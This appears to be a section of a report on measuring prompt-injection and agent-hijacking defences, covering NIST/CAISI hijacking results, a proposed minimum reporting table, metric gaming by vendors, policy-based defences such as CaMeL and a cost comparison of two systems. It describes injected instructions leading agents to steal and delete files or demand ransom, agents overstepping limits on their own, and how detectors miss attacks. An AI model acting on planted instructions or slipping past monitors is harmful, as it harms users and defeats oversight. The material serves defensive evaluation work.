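Of the official publications, NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* has the most specific advice on attacks. It recommends adaptive attacks, separate results for each attack goal, and repeated attempts. In the experiments behind this advice, CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some user tasks and tested them on others. The ASR was 11% for the strongest existing attack and 81% for the strongest new one.

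CAISI also tried five attack goals. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the most severe was stealing and deleting files, then demanding a ransom. The average ASR was 57% with one attempt per attack and 80% with 25. CAISI recommends reporting results separately for each goal because an average over such different harms is hard to use. The post's recommendations do not include reporting detection rates or false alarms.

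CAISI says that it and the UK institute later helped analyse the public competition against 13 models. The companies' filters were switched off during that competition, so there were no alarms to count.

Detection gets much more attention in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring AI agents for unexpected activity, validating the monitors and retaining evidence. But it is about incidents in which an agent oversteps its limits on its own. Its definition excludes actions directed by an "adversarial source", such as those an agent takes when it obeys a planted email. A company could still apply the same practices to hijacked agents.

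None of this guidance appears to require joint figures for attack success and detection, so for now a buyer who wants them will have to ask the vendor.

### A minimum report

The table combines recommendations from researchers and official sources with what the formal analysis implies about undetected success. Parts marked "Inferred" follow from that analysis rather than from a published recommendation.

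| Item | What to publish | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend, and which harms count | Chouldechova and colleagues; Narisetty and colleagues |
| Joint outcomes | The number of attacks that succeeded with an alarm, succeeded without one, failed with one and failed without one | Inferred |
| Attempt budget | Success after several numbers of attempts, with an equal-budget baseline for jailbreaks | *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*; NIST's hijacking post |
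| False alarms | The FPR on the product's own harmless work, and the share of tasks interrupted | *Passing the Test You Trained On* |
| Utility | User tasks completed, with and without an attack | *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*; Narisetty and colleagues |
| Judge error | False successes and missed successes, for each system and attack | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Timing | Whether each alarm came before or after the harm, and who received it | Inferred, except that Shaw recommends checking whether the operator learns of blocked attacks |
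| Uncertainty | The number of distinct test cases, intervals, and variation between complete runs | *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*; NIST's draft guide, as Smith describes it |
| Traces | A record of every attempt, with versions and dates | *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*; *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* |

The false-alarm figures and the joint outcomes must come from the same threshold. Otherwise a vendor could publish the detection rate from a sensitive setting and the false-alarm rate from a strict one.

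A detector that blocks what it flags makes the joint counts harder to interpret, because the attacks it stops are counted as "failed with an alarm" along with flagged attacks that would have failed anyway. To separate them, a tester can repeat the test in a simulated environment with blocking switched off, much as LLMail-Inject let its assistant process flagged emails. The report can then give both the number of attacks that got through and the number that the detector prevented.

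A developer could publish all nine items and still make a product look better than it is. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed without an alarm. If the tester adds 900 crude attacks that never work, the undetected success rate falls from 10% to 1%, although the product is just as vulnerable. Reporting the joint counts separately for each attack method prevents this, because the crude attacks then have their own row.

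Developers can also gain an advantage by choosing the threshold on the test data, as Liu did for all fifteen detectors. A report is more credible if the developer sets the threshold on separate data and fixes the attacks and stopping rule before the final run. Publishing a fingerprint of the test set beforehand, like Shaw's, would let outsiders check that it did not change.

Some of these proposals take little work, so small teams could adopt them even if the full set is too much. A team that already runs a detector during its attack test only has to save the detector's decision next to the judge's verdict. Liu's false-alarm test is also easy to run because it needs neither attacks nor a language model.

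Other items are expensive, and even researchers who call for better reporting omit some of them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends repeated runs and human labels from a documented procedure, but its own study includes neither. Maple and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models because running every version of each attack would have cost too much. They ask authors to report only the versions they tested. That rule is sensible for the whole list. A small team can run fewer attempts, report wide intervals and avoid ranking products.

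Chouldechova and colleagues don't require a rate from red teams that aim only to find examples of failure. Someone who discovers a way to make an agent leak files should tell the developer promptly, even if they don't know how often it works.

Publishing traces can help attackers, since they contain attacks that worked. Shaw released the test program and the method but is withholding the full set of attacks and the results for each scenario until the final version of the paper is public. A company could instead show its traces to an independent auditor. It can also state the FPR at which its detector runs without revealing the threshold.

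Secrecy still makes results harder to verify. Outsiders found the faults in earlier benchmarks by examining scenarios, code and individual answers. If nobody outside the company has seen the traces, readers have to trust that the judge counted the right tool calls.

Detectors may also change faster than anyone can publish results about them. Anthropic, for example, changed the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 several times within three months of its launch. With a date and version number, readers can at least identify which product the figures describe. After each update, the developer can rerun a text detector on the saved attacks and harmless outputs, which takes far less work than a new attack test.

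This quick check would reveal whether an update had made the detector worse at catching known attacks or had caused more false alarms. It would not measure how well the new version handles an attacker who adapts to it, and its results will look too good if the developer trains on the saved attacks. Detectors that intervene during a run also need fresh runs, because the agent may act differently after each intervention. A company could reasonably run the quick check with every update and the adaptive test a few times a year, as long as it dates the two results separately.

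### Defences that raise no alarm

Some defences, such as CaMeL and Progent, apply a policy to each tool call, whatever the model has read, and don't try to recognise attacks. If the policy forbids sending files to strangers, an injected instruction to send one will fail, possibly without raising an alarm. A buyer who looked only at detection rates would see 0% and might reject a very good defence.

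Joint counts are fairer to a defence that prevents attacks without raising alarms. Its prevented attacks count as failures without an alarm, which do no harm, and its undetected success rate equals its ASR. The missing alarms still matter to an operator who wants to block the sender. The defence could provide them by raising an alarm for each forbidden call, but evaluations would then have to count forbidden calls during harmless work as false alarms.

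The threat model is especially important for these defences. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's original results, in which it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Kashyap and colleagues got a much worse result for CaMeL, but they used different attacks and a different model, so the two results need not conflict. A buyer needs to know which kinds of attack each test included.

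Controlling an agent's actions also does not prevent some harms. A planted document might cause an agent to write a misleading summary without making any forbidden tool calls, and CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of attack. If a buyer's staff make decisions based on such summaries, the test should count a misleading summary as a successful attack.

These defences can have serious drawbacks even when they raise no false alarms. One is the approval requests that the protocol of Narisetty and colleagues counts. Some requests are hard to avoid because the task requires untrusted text to influence an action, as when a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting to the calendar. A report should give the number of requests per harmless task next to the false alarms.

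Shaw's test of Llama 3.1 8B shows why reports must also include utility. One defence gave the model only the tools that the user's request seemed to need. The ASR was zero both with and without the defence, but the share of harmless tasks that failed rose from 8.3% to 16.7%. The test had only 12 harmless tasks, so the rise is a single extra failure and may be due to chance. If a larger test gave the same result, it would show that the defence disrupted work without stopping any of the attacks tested.

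### A costed choice between two systems

With these figures, a buyer can estimate which of two products would cost less to run. Consider two hypothetical systems that complete the same share of user tasks:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed without an alarm | 4% | 1% |
| Attacks that succeed, with an alarm after the harm | 0% | 7% |
| Total ASR | 4% | 8% |
| False alarms per 10,000 harmless tasks | 10 | 300 |

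By ASR, A is twice as good. By undetected success rate, B is four times as good. A also has far fewer false alarms.

Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 unit of staff time, harm that nobody detects costs 100, and harm that staff catch afterwards costs 20. These costs are only illustrative. If the buyer faces *n* attacks for every 10,000 harmless tasks, the total costs are:

Cost of A = 0.04 × 100 × *n* + 10 = 4*n* + 10

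Cost of B = 0.01 × 100 × *n* + 0.07 × 20 × *n* + 300 = 2.4*n* + 300

A and B cost the same when 1.6*n* = 290, so B is cheaper above about 181 attacks. With 10 attacks, A costs 50 and B costs 324. With 1,000 attacks, A costs 4,010 and B costs 2,700.

At the break-even point, attacks make up about 1.8% of all traffic, which is a lot for most products. With these costs, a company that is rarely attacked should choose A and accept that it will not notice the few attacks that succeed. B is better for a company that expects a sustained campaign.

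The answer depends heavily on how much an alarm helps once the harm has happened. In the next table, only the weight given to harm that staff catch afterwards changes.

| Cost of harm caught afterwards | Total cost of B | B is cheaper above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.35*n* + 300 | 109 attacks |
| 20 | 2.4*n* + 300 | 181 attacks |
| 40 | 3.8*n* + 300 | 1,450 attacks |
| 50 | 4.5*n* + 300 | Never |

A bank that can usually recall a fraudulent payment may be near the top of this table, and a law firm whose agent leaks a client's documents is probably near the bottom. Once the cost exceeds about 43, A is cheaper however many attacks there are. A report that gave B's detection rate but not the timing of its alarms would omit information needed to choose between A and B.

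The size of the test also matters. If B's developer ran 100 attacks and one succeeded without an alarm, the 95% interval for that rate would be about 0.2% to 5.4%. At the upper end, with the original costs and everything else unchanged, B would cost more than A for any number of attacks. If the developer ran 1,000 attacks and 10 succeeded without an alarm, the interval would be about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even at the upper end, B would then become cheaper than A, although the break-even point would rise to about 360 attacks.

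The calculation leaves out alarms on attacks that fail. These take up staff time, but they can also let the company lock out an attacker before a later attempt works. The calculation also assumes equal utility. If B's interruptions caused 100 more of the 10,000 harmless tasks to fail, at a cost of 5 each, the break-even point would rise to about 494 attacks.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises against combining the measures into a single score because this can hide how much each contributes, although many buyers would prefer one. Shaw's paper includes such a score, balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks that fail and the share of harmless tasks that succeed. The paper's published rates for GPT-5.6 terra give a balanced accuracy of 95.0% with no defence, 93.1% with a model that reviews tool calls and 97.1% with restricted tools.

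The ASRs behind those scores differ by one attack out of 43, and Shaw warns against naming a best defence on that evidence, even though the scores look like a clear ranking. Balanced accuracy also gives equal weight to one more successful attack in 100 and one more failed task in 100. That might be reasonable for an agent that drafts social media posts, but not for one that can make payments.

The total cost in the example is also a single score, but it depends on the buyer's own costs and expected number of attacks, so no vendor can calculate it in advance for every customer. A vendor who wants to advertise one number could publish the costs and expected number of attacks used to calculate it, so that buyers can substitute their own.
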